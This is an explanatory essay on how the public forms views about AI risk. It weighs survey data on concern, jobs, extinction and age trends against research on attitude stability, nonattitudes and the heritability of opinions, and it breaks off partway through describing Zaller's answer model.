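# How the public forms views on AI risk, and whether those views are stable, random or heritable

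## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Public opinion on AI risk is what ordinary people think and feel about the harms that artificial intelligence might cause. Pollsters measure it mostly with surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the earliest from 2014. Two older lines of research bear on how to interpret the answers. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how many citizens hold views on policy at all, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers changed over time as if by chance. Geneticists and psychologists have compared twins since the 1970s to learn whether social and political leanings are partly inborn.

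The claim is that most people's opinions are either heritable or random, and that only the highly educated are an exception. "Random" here means that the person had no view before being asked and picked an answer on the spot. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. It describes a population, so a heritability of 50% does not mean that half of a person's opinion came from their genes.

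No academic obviously defends the full claim, but some defend parts of it. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe (2018) argued in a conference paper that what looks like strong and broad ideology in the public is "ideological innocence for most people", meaning that most people have no organised left or right outlook. The part about heritability comes from twin studies. The exception for educated people is the least clear part and the source of most of the claim's problems.

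In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The claim matters in practice because a legislator will probably take those figures for the public's judgement. If the claim holds, they reflect temperament and random answers more than judgement.

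If most people answer from temperament or at random, argument would also be mostly wasted, and changing the message should make little lasting difference. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and they contrast such messages with more concrete ones. This makes sense if people have views that a better message could influence. Some evidence supports the more pessimistic view. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants' ratings of the arguments, their changes in probability and their written comments were often hard to reconcile.

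The worry is much older than AI. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), tie it to whether voters can hold politicians accountable for policy. If politicians and the media can easily sway citizens' opinions, they write, quoting the political scientist Christopher Achen, "democratic theory loses its starting point".

### Two readings

The claim is ambiguous at the words about education, and the two ways of taking them are close to opposites.

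The claim could mean that people with little education have inherited or random opinions, while educated people reason their way to theirs (the reasoning reading). For example, three people might be asked whether they agree that the government should slow AI down. One person without a degree agrees because new things have always made them uneasy. Another agrees because "agree" was the first option on the list. A graduate weighs what they know about accidents and jobs, and could agree or disagree.

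On the expression reading, inherited leanings show *only* in the educated, and everyone else answers more or less at random. Two people may be equally uneasy by temperament, but the educated one has learned which position on AI goes with that unease. The other may not connect the feeling to the question, so their answers vary. *How the heritability of politics works?* (2022), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that people may be born with certain values but need education to learn where those values put them politically.

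The post responded to *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (Kalmoe and Johnson, 2021), which found conservatism much more heritable among the politically best-informed American twins than among the less informed half. Studies like this measure political knowledge by how many factual questions about politics a person answers correctly. Political knowledge is related to schooling but distinct from it, and the blog post conflates the two. Kalmoe himself put the point in terms of knowledge, telling Dolan (2021), in *New research indicates political knowledge facilitates the expression of innate ideological predispositions*, "You need political knowledge to translate your general political tendencies into specific views."

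The two readings lead to different expectations, and some kinds of evidence separate them better than others.

| What to look at | Reasoning reading | Expression reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do the less educated repeat their answers? | Some do (the inherited opinions), some don't | Mostly not |
| Heritability among the less educated | Moderate or high, depending on how many answer at random | Low |
| Do the highly educated repeat their answers? | Yes, unless a good argument comes along | Yes |
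| Heritability among the highly educated | Low | High |
| Effect of a good argument | Moves the educated | Moves few people, except by showing them which side fits their leanings |

Steady answers from graduates fit both explanations, so finding them does little to settle the question. Low heritability among the less educated is weaker evidence against the reasoning explanation than it looks, because random answers lower heritability and a defender can always say that many of the answers are random. Finding that highly educated people's opinions are more heritable than other people's would be strong evidence against the reasoning explanation.

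Educated people's views on AI risk could be both heritable and carefully considered. Inherited differences in temperament may lead two people to different conclusions even when both reason carefully.

People also pick up opinions from a party, a workplace, a spouse or the news, so "inherited", "random" and "reasoned" don't cover every case. Freeder and colleagues found that people who know which positions go with which party hold much more stable views, if they agree with their own party. Some of them chose the party because they cared about the issue, and others adopted the position because their party held it. Their views look equally stable in both cases. An opinion adopted from a party is hardly random, but it doesn't quite seem inherited or reasoned either.

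AI is a new issue, so even educated people may not have learned yet which side their leanings belong on. If so, the expression reading predicts that opinion will start out unsorted and then divide. Something like that has happened in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, and that the figures are now 61% and 44%. But liberals reacting to events, or following politicians they trust, would produce the same numbers, and the polls did not collect genetic data.

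### Survey vocabulary

An attitude is a person's lasting evaluation of something, as distinct from the answer they give on one occasion. A nonattitude is an answer from someone who has no prior view on the question. The two look identical on a questionnaire, because an answer of "somewhat concerned" doesn't show whether the person already held that view. Attitudes also include more than beliefs. Dreksler and colleagues separate what people think about AI from how they feel about it and how they act, and they note that most AI survey questions ask what people think. They add that there is still no agreed theory of what an attitude is, after almost a century of research.

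Poll results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of being selected. Many online polls instead recruit people who have signed up to take surveys, then give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, weighted answers this way in an April 2023 online poll of 2,444 US adults on AI risk. Weighting can correct the mix of ages or education levels, but not differences the pollster never measured. For example, people who take online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, which could affect their views on AI risk.

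Aggregate stability means that the share of the public giving each answer stays the same from one survey to the next, while individual stability means that the same person gives the same answer again. Measuring individual stability requires a panel study, in which researchers question the same people more than once. Most polls use a new sample each time.

These can be very different. In a hypothetical example, a pollster asks ten people whether AI development should go slower, stay at the same pace or go faster, and asks them again a year later.

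| Number of people | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slower | Slower |
| 2 | Slower | Same pace |
| 1 | Same pace | Same pace |
| 1 | Same pace | Slower |
| 1 | Same pace | Faster |
| 1 | Faster | Faster |
| 1 | Faster | Slower |

Five of the ten people changed their answers between the two surveys, but the totals in both were five for slower, three for the same pace and two for faster. A newspaper would report that opinion had not moved.

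Quinnipiac University Poll reported in September 2026 that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Aggregate opinion was therefore stable over six months, but totals from polls like this don't show whether individuals kept their views or changed them in ways that roughly cancelled out.

Variance and correlation measure this. Variance is how spread out a set of answers is, calculated by squaring each answer's distance from the average and then averaging the squares. With slower scored as 1, the same pace as 2 and faster as 3, the average in the example is 1.7 and the variance is 0.61 in both surveys. If all ten people had given the same answer, the variance would be zero. Variance is also what twin researchers mean by the "differences between people" that they divide into genetic and other parts.

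A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect match in order and spacing). The test-retest correlation is the correlation between the same people's answers at two times. For the ten people it is about 0.34, even though the totals are the same both times. If people answered by chance, it would be close to zero in a large sample.

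Freeder and colleagues describe correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 as weak and barely visible on a graph, and 0.50 to 0.60 as only slightly better. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, correlations for single questions on economic policy averaged 0.43.

A low correlation alone doesn't show whether people lack a settled opinion or have one that was recorded badly because of a vague question or a careless tick. Bad recording of this kind is called measurement error. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. Researchers have disagreed for decades about which explanation is right, because a public with firm views and bad questionnaires can produce the same data as a public with no views.

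### Four questions in place of one

The claim is easier to test in pieces:

1. Do people have views on the subject before a pollster asks?
2. Do they keep those views?
3. Do the differences between people track genetic differences?
4. Does education alter any of this?

Whether people have real views, whether those views are stable and whether they are heritable are separate questions. Someone can have a real view in March and a different, equally real one in September, after losing a job. A person with no view can look steady by always choosing the middle option. Opinions can also be very stable without being very heritable, if people got them from their town or church and kept them.

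Researchers disagree about how stable people's policy views are. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. An analysis published by LSE (2023) found that policy attitudes are generally highly stable, and most stable among people with degrees. If both are roughly right, education matters, but it is too simple to divide the public into a small thoughtful elite and a mass with random views. Stable views can also have little to do with schooling. According to Peter Levine's summary, Converse found small "issue publics" with steady opinions on the one subject that concerned them, including many Black Americans on questions of race. A freelance illustrator with no degree might belong to an issue public on AI.

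### What "AI risk" covers

All four questions depend on what the views are about, and pollsters use "AI risk" for very different things. An early American survey listed "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence" alongside water crises and large terrorist attacks. The questionnaire, reproduced in Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, defined the AI consequences as intended or unintended ones that cause widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment. A respondent thinking of layoffs and another thinking of a robot uprising could both have ticked that item.

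Later surveys often cover more specific risks, including everyday ones such as those to privacy and work. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, 66% of the public expected AI's effect on privacy by 2040 to be more negative than positive, and 55% expected the same for employment. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans, whose fears included depending on AI for thinking. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* presented participants with 16 concerns, from low-quality AI content and plagiarism to authoritarian control. It also compared people's worry about themselves with their worry about society, and only 2.4% of participants worried more about themselves.

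The most extreme risk is human extinction, and pollsters ask about it in different ways. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. Rethink Priorities asked about the risk of extinction within 10 and within 50 years. A person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat while thinking it very unlikely, so their concern implies almost nothing about how likely they think extinction is. Pollsters also distinguish AI from the people using it. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

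Some of the best-known survey questions don't mention any harm. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports whether people feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll about the pace of development. Answers to these questions may reflect a general mood more than a belief about any danger.

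So the claim could easily be true of one risk and false of another. Most adults have worked or know someone who has lost a job, and they can draw on that experience when asked about automation. Nobody has comparable experience of extinction by AI, so if nonattitudes are common about any AI risk, they are likely to be common about this one.

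## What people now say about AI and its risks

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but nearly all of the increase came in 2023. Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans, in almost the same words, whether AI's growing role in everyday life leaves them mostly concerned, mostly excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the whole series. The latest survey, in late June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew also published the answers by age. All figures below are percentages.

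| Survey | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| Jun 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Jun 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

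Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out. A change in Pew's wording can't explain the rise, because it came a year earlier. The 2021 question had referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Since 2023 the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and a survey of this size can barely detect changes that small.

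While overall concern stayed flat from 2023 to 2026, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Each age group has a larger margin of error than the whole sample, so a change of three or four points in one year means little, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell in every survey. Panel studies, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are needed to tell whether individuals changed their minds.

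The age pattern is some evidence against the idea that most answers are random, because chance should affect every age group alike. But a 13-point rise could occur if only about one in eight young adults changed their minds for a reason, even if the rest were guessing.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew found no real improvement in attitudes, but it asked a different question, and someone could easily come to expect less harm from AI while still feeling uneasy about it. Both pollsters found that opinion ended up roughly where it was in 2023, and both found the largest recent change among young adults. Among Gallup's 18-to-29-year-olds, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

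Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52% chose that answer and only 9% said AI did more good. Quinnipiac's September poll reported no middle answer, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup about society in general, but the gap is big enough to suggest that many people with mixed feelings pick a side when they aren't offered a middle answer.

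### Why young adults stand out

Young people have also become less enthusiastic about AI. In another Gallup survey, described in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share of Gen Z respondents who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year. The share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%, and the share who said they were angry rose. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people in February and March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

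Younger adults use AI more than older ones but are more likely to expect it to have a negative effect on society, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain these concerns. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026, in which 57% of people under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of people aged 50 and over. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect a negative effect, at 48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

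Jobs are a plausible reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found a similar rise, from 62% to 75%, in a single year. People starting their careers have an obvious motive to follow news about hiring. If that news changed their minds, they were responding to events rather than guessing, but neither pollster tested whether it did.

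Whether the young are more worried than the old depends on the question. In Pew's series, people aged 65 and over are still the most concerned group. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, found the reverse when they polled 2,519 US adults online in October 2025. Asked to rate how risky AI would be for society on a five-point scale, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the top two points, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

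The likely explanation is that Pew measures concern relative to excitement, so someone with mild worries and no excitement counts as more concerned than excited. Only 4% of the oldest group feel more excited than concerned. Older adults are also less sure what AI will do, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026).

### The everyday risks

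More Americans worry about job loss than about any other harm from AI, according to the largest survey that compares risks, reported in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were about each. Job loss worried 64% of them at least somewhat, followed by cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Criminal use and surveillance were also near the top, but no other harm worried a majority.

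Independent pollsters got similar results on jobs, which matters because an AI company has an interest in what the public fears. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected this over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

Anthropic points out that the leading fears about AI all have precedents. Automation had already cost people jobs, smartphones had made people dependent, and social media had spread misinformation. Someone who has never thought much about AI could still have an opinion on these risks by assuming that AI will have similar effects.

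People also expect AI to make some things better. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an index that Axios and the polling firm CivicScience built from the answers of more than 7,300 US adults in October 2026. Overall sentiment was negative, at 42 out of 100, yet people expected AI to speed up economic growth without adding jobs. If their answers reflected only a general dislike of AI, they would presumably expect it to be bad for growth too.

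People also worry about privacy and human relationships. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure and 3% more secure. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people. Asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose and 36% that it would free us to find more of it. The report describes its respondents as US adults in some places and as adult users of language models in others, so its figures may leave out people who avoid chatbots.

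In most of these surveys, people see more danger for others than for themselves. In the poll by Eom and colleagues, 49% chose one of the top two points on the scale for risk to society, 35% for risk to the average American and 24% for risk to themselves. Pew found a smaller gap, with 40% expecting a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting one on themselves. This could be ordinary optimism about one's own life, but people could also reasonably think that AI might damage elections, for example, without affecting them much personally.

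### Extinction and loss of control

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, only 4% of US adults picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. By contrast, in a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

Three news stories from the same month also reported that most Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributed a similar finding to a Politico poll. The stories appeared within three days of each other and may all describe the same poll.

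Concern about extinction by AI has grown, but much less than the headline figures of 4% and 73% suggest. The 4% comes from Rethink Priorities, which asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, and someone who picked nuclear war could still have been very concerned about AI. YouGov's figures are a better guide to change because they compare concern about the same outcome in 2023 and 2026. Over that period, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives.

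The 2026 figures also depend heavily on how directly the pollster asks. In Anthropic's list of 20 harms, AI "going rogue" ranked below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism. Every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents and only the top three worried more than half, so the share worried about rogue AI must be between a quarter and a half, well below 73%.

Timing may explain part of the difference, since Quinnipiac polled ten months later, after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents. The format probably matters too, because Quinnipiac asked about the threat to human survival on its own, whereas Anthropic's list also included job loss and surveillance, which could draw attention away from rogue AI. A rogue AI might also do a lot of damage without threatening everyone's survival.

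In all of these polls, the pollster raised the danger first. There is less evidence about what people mention on their own, but it suggests they mostly mention everyday harms. Pew found in 2021 that job loss was among the top reasons for Americans' concern about AI. Job loss and cognitive dependency were among the leading fears when Anthropic interviewed 81,000 Claude users, although users of one chatbot don't represent the whole public.

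Loss of control seems to be a more familiar worry than extinction. Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam in September 2025, said the views in Pew's surveys were driven partly by a fear that AI is "fundamentally uncontrollable". A year later, Fortune reported an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Many people probably have a vague sense that nobody is in charge of AI, and agree that extinction is worrying once a pollster brings it up.

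### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Overall, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said the products made them nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more people were excited than nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous than people elsewhere. Pew also found less concern in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed than in the United States, according to Faverio and Kikuchi's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026).

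Views on jobs differ especially widely between countries. In the United States, 67% of people expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, as did 68% in Canada. More than 60% expected the opposite in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India. Trust in government differs even more, with 31% of Americans and 81% of Singaporeans trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly.

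Some of the differences between countries may come from who answers online surveys. Stanford HAI notes that Nigerian respondents to another multinational survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. Other online polls in poorer countries probably have the same problem, but that wouldn't explain why Japan and Canada differ so much on jobs.

Opinion can also change quickly within a country. In India, the share of people who were nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Genes don't change in a year, so inherited temperament can't have caused the rise, though it could still help explain why some Indians are more nervous than others.

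### Experts and people who build AI

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public on most subjects. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. On medical care the figures were 84% and 44%. Few in either group expected AI to be good for elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

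Experts also expect faster adoption of AI than the public does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 specialists in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. (The AI Index gives the expert figure as 80% in its highlights but 18% in its main text.) When the two groups disagreed about what AI would be able to do, the public usually expected slower progress. In mathematics, however, the public gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

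The public expects less from AI and worries about it more. These views are compatible because the harms people worry about most, such as chatbots making students lazy or helping scammers write emails, don't require very advanced AI.

The widest gap is between the public and people who work at an AI company. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A summary of the study on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, surveyed in August 2026. It also reports that the two groups had similar views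 of what AI can already do.

Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each group. If most members of the public had answered at random, their answers to the two questions would have been nearly unrelated.

This suggests that ordinary people's answers follow much the same logic as those of people who build AI, and that the disagreement is mainly about how capable AI will become. But people may not have thought about unemployment before the survey. Someone could work out an answer on the spot from a general belief that AI is powerful, and give a different one next year.

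### What people know and how much they care

Yam told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that 95% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

Regular use is less common. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 49% of adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily. YouGov (2026) found in the same month that 63% had used AI of some kind but 23% used it regularly. Rainie and Anderson give a higher figure of 65% for use of a language model in the past week, but there is the same doubt about whether their sample included non-users.

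People are fairly confident in their knowledge of AI. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it. Actual knowledge is patchier. Eom and colleagues found that 74% knew AI could be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, but 18% agreed that a well-written prompt would always get the truth from AI, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer to identify people without an opinion, Yam explained. In February 2026, 13% of respondents were unsure whether AI's effect on society would be good or bad, 16% whether it was advancing too quickly, and 19% how it would affect them personally. People find policy questions harder to answer. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 survey across all 50 states, about a third of respondents were unsure whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough.

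These shares probably understate the number of people with no prior view, because someone without one can also choose a middle answer. Pew's question about concern and excitement had no "not sure" option in 2026. Only 1% declined to answer, while 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Some of them must have been torn and others indifferent, but the totals don't show how many were in each group.

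People with less education are moderately more likely to be undecided. In the 50-state survey, 38% of people with a high school education or less were unsure about regulation, compared with 28% of college graduates. Eom and colleagues found a similar gap on whether industry should fund AI research, where 31% of the less educated group and 20% of graduates neither agreed nor disagreed.

The same poll found almost no difference between people with and without degrees in how risky they thought AI was. In both groups, 48% saw it as highly risky for society, and political party made little difference either. Anthropic, however, found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten percentage points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Even on regulation, most people without a degree gave a definite answer, while more than a quarter of graduates didn't.

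People can give a definite answer about AI without holding a strong opinion, and AI doesn't seem to be central to most people's lives. Yam said it was not "very front of mind" for the general public. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens in the spring to pick all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", which are fairly mild words. Not many people treat AI as a moral issue either. Only 24% of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that creating AI was a matter of right and wrong, while 39% disagreed and 37% did neither.

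Slowing AI down is a popular position, but people may not hold it strongly. Pew found in February 2026 that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

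Yet when Anthropic asked people in late 2025 to choose the three steps that would do most to ensure AI benefits humanity, only 27% included slowing it down for safety, while 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm. Some of the gap may reflect growing concern during 2026, but people can support a slowdown when a pollster suggests it and still rank other measures higher.

The AP-NORC poll found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, so even voters who care a lot about it may find it hard to show that in how they vote.

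## How a survey answer is produced

When researchers ask people the same policy question twice, a few months apart, typically only about half give the same answer both times. People may change their answers because they have no view, because the question is vague, or because they have mixed feelings and lean one way in March and the other in June. The claim that most opinions are random can be true only if people with no view are very common.

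### Fixed opinions and coin tosses

Converse argued in 1964 that many people's answers to policy questions were close to random. His evidence came from a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews in a row, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side twice.

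Americans' answers about which party they belonged to were much more stable than their answers to policy questions. The test-retest correlation was above 0.70 for party and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for policy questions. Among the policy questions, answers on school desegregation and guaranteed jobs were more stable than answers on foreign aid. The least stable answers were on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business.

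People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors. Converse concluded that few people were moving from one real opinion to another. He proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people never change their opinion and everyone else answers at random.

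Suppose that 6 people in 20 have fixed opinions and the other 14 answer by tossing a coin each time. On average, 7 of the coin-tossers will give the same answer twice, which together with the 6 makes the 13 in 20 that Converse saw. The other 7 will switch sides. Since only coin-tossers switch, the second and third answers of these 7 should be uncorrelated. The 13 who gave the same answer twice include 6 with fixed opinions and 7 who repeated themselves by chance, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be 6/13, or about 0.46.

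Converse ran this test on the question about private business. Working from the real answers, he predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for everyone else, and found 0.004 and 0.49. The fit was very close, but he had picked the question most likely to fit, because it was abstract and little happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The other questions fitted less well, and Converse accepted that some people had really changed their minds on those. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a settled view on private business, and that none of the issues he studied had a clear majority with settled views.

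He also expected critics to blame the questions, so he looked separately at people who had raised an issue themselves during the interview. Their answers on that issue were almost as steady as party loyalty, so the questions worked for people who cared. This doesn't settle whether the questions were to blame, because people who care may also have stronger views, and a vague question is less likely to put someone with a strong view on the wrong side.

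### Steady attitudes and vague questions

Achen (1975) argued that the questions were at fault. When he estimated how vague they were and allowed for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. For example, someone might want slightly stricter rules on AI two years in a row. They might agree the first year that the government should "do more", then choose the middle option the next year because they took "more" to mean something bigger.

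The usual way to express this is a simple model:

answer = attitude + error

Two interviews are not enough to separate real attitude change from measurement error in this model. A correlation of 0.50 between the two sets of answers could mean that attitudes never changed and half the variance was error, or that there was no error and attitudes changed a lot. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third interview can help, because real changes of mind build up over time, while random errors in answering do not.

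Researchers call each round of interviews a wave. If r12 is the correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2, and so on, the model implies:

- r12 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to wave 2
- r23 = reliability × stability from wave 2 to wave 3
- r13 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to wave 2 × stability from wave 2 to wave 3

Stability here means the correlation between people's true attitudes in two waves, with the error taken out. Multiplying r12 by r23 and dividing by r13 cancels the stabilities:

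reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

Suppose that r12 and r23 are both 0.50 and r13 is 0.45. Reliability is then 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.45, or about 0.56, so about 44% of the variance in answers is error. The stability of attitudes between neighbouring waves is 0.50 / 0.56, or about 0.90, so the attitudes changed little even though the answers correlate at only 0.50.

This depends on several assumptions:

- Errors are unrelated to people's attitudes and to their errors in other waves. This fails if people remember their last answer and repeat it.
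- The question is equally reliable in every wave.
- Attitudes in wave 1 affect attitudes in wave 3 only through wave 2. This fails if people change their minds and then change back.

The results can be sensitive to these assumptions. If r13 in the example were 0.50 instead of 0.45, reliability would fall to 0.50 and stability would rise to 1.00, so slowly changing views would appear not to change at all. *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* makes this criticism of research on media habits, where the assumption about wave 1 often fails, which can lead researchers to overestimate stability.

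*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the formula to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.66 for attitude questions and 0.92 for factual questions, such as those about age or schooling. People's underlying beliefs and values were mostly very stable, with few stability estimates below 0.80.

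The formula failed for a question about how much confidence people had in those running the executive branch. It gave an estimated reliability of 10.0, but reliability is a share and can't be more than 1. The 2008 election had changed who ran the branch, so people's answers in 2010 were almost unrelated to their answers in 2006.

Stability in this sense can be high even when public opinion changes. The share of people with hardly any confidence in banks rose from 15% in 2006 to 42% in 2010, yet Hout and Hastings estimated an average stability of 0.72, because the people who trusted banks most at the start still tended to trust them more than others did. Concern about AI could likewise rise across the whole public while people keep their places relative to each other.

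The formula can't settle the argument with Converse, however, because it counts anything that doesn't last from one wave to the next as error, whether it came from the question or the person. In the example with 6 fixed opinions and 14 coin-tossers, the correlation between any two waves is 0.30, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.30 and a stability of 1.00. A researcher would conclude that everyone had a perfectly stable attitude and that the question was very unreliable, even though 70% of people had no attitude.

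Reliability also seems to depend on the question. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, compared 96 attitude questions from five three-wave surveys and found that those with more response options tended to be more reliable. In the General Social Survey, beliefs about race were among the least reliable answers, with a midpoint reliability of 0.49. Hout and Hastings say low reliability can mean that people haven't thought about a question, but they doubt this is true of race in the United States. They suspect that either the questions were poor or the 2008 election changed what they meant to people.

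### Mixed feelings

Some people have plenty of thoughts about an issue but have never put them together into one opinion. John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* proposed that this is common, and described how such people answer in three steps:

1. Receive. A person comes across a message, such as a senator's warning about AI, and understands it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages.
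2. Accept. The person either keeps the message in mind as a reason for or against something, which Zaller calls a consideration, or rejects it. People tend to reject messages that clash with their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. They often notice through a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand.
3. Sample. When an interviewer asks a question, the person answers from whichever considerations come to mind first.

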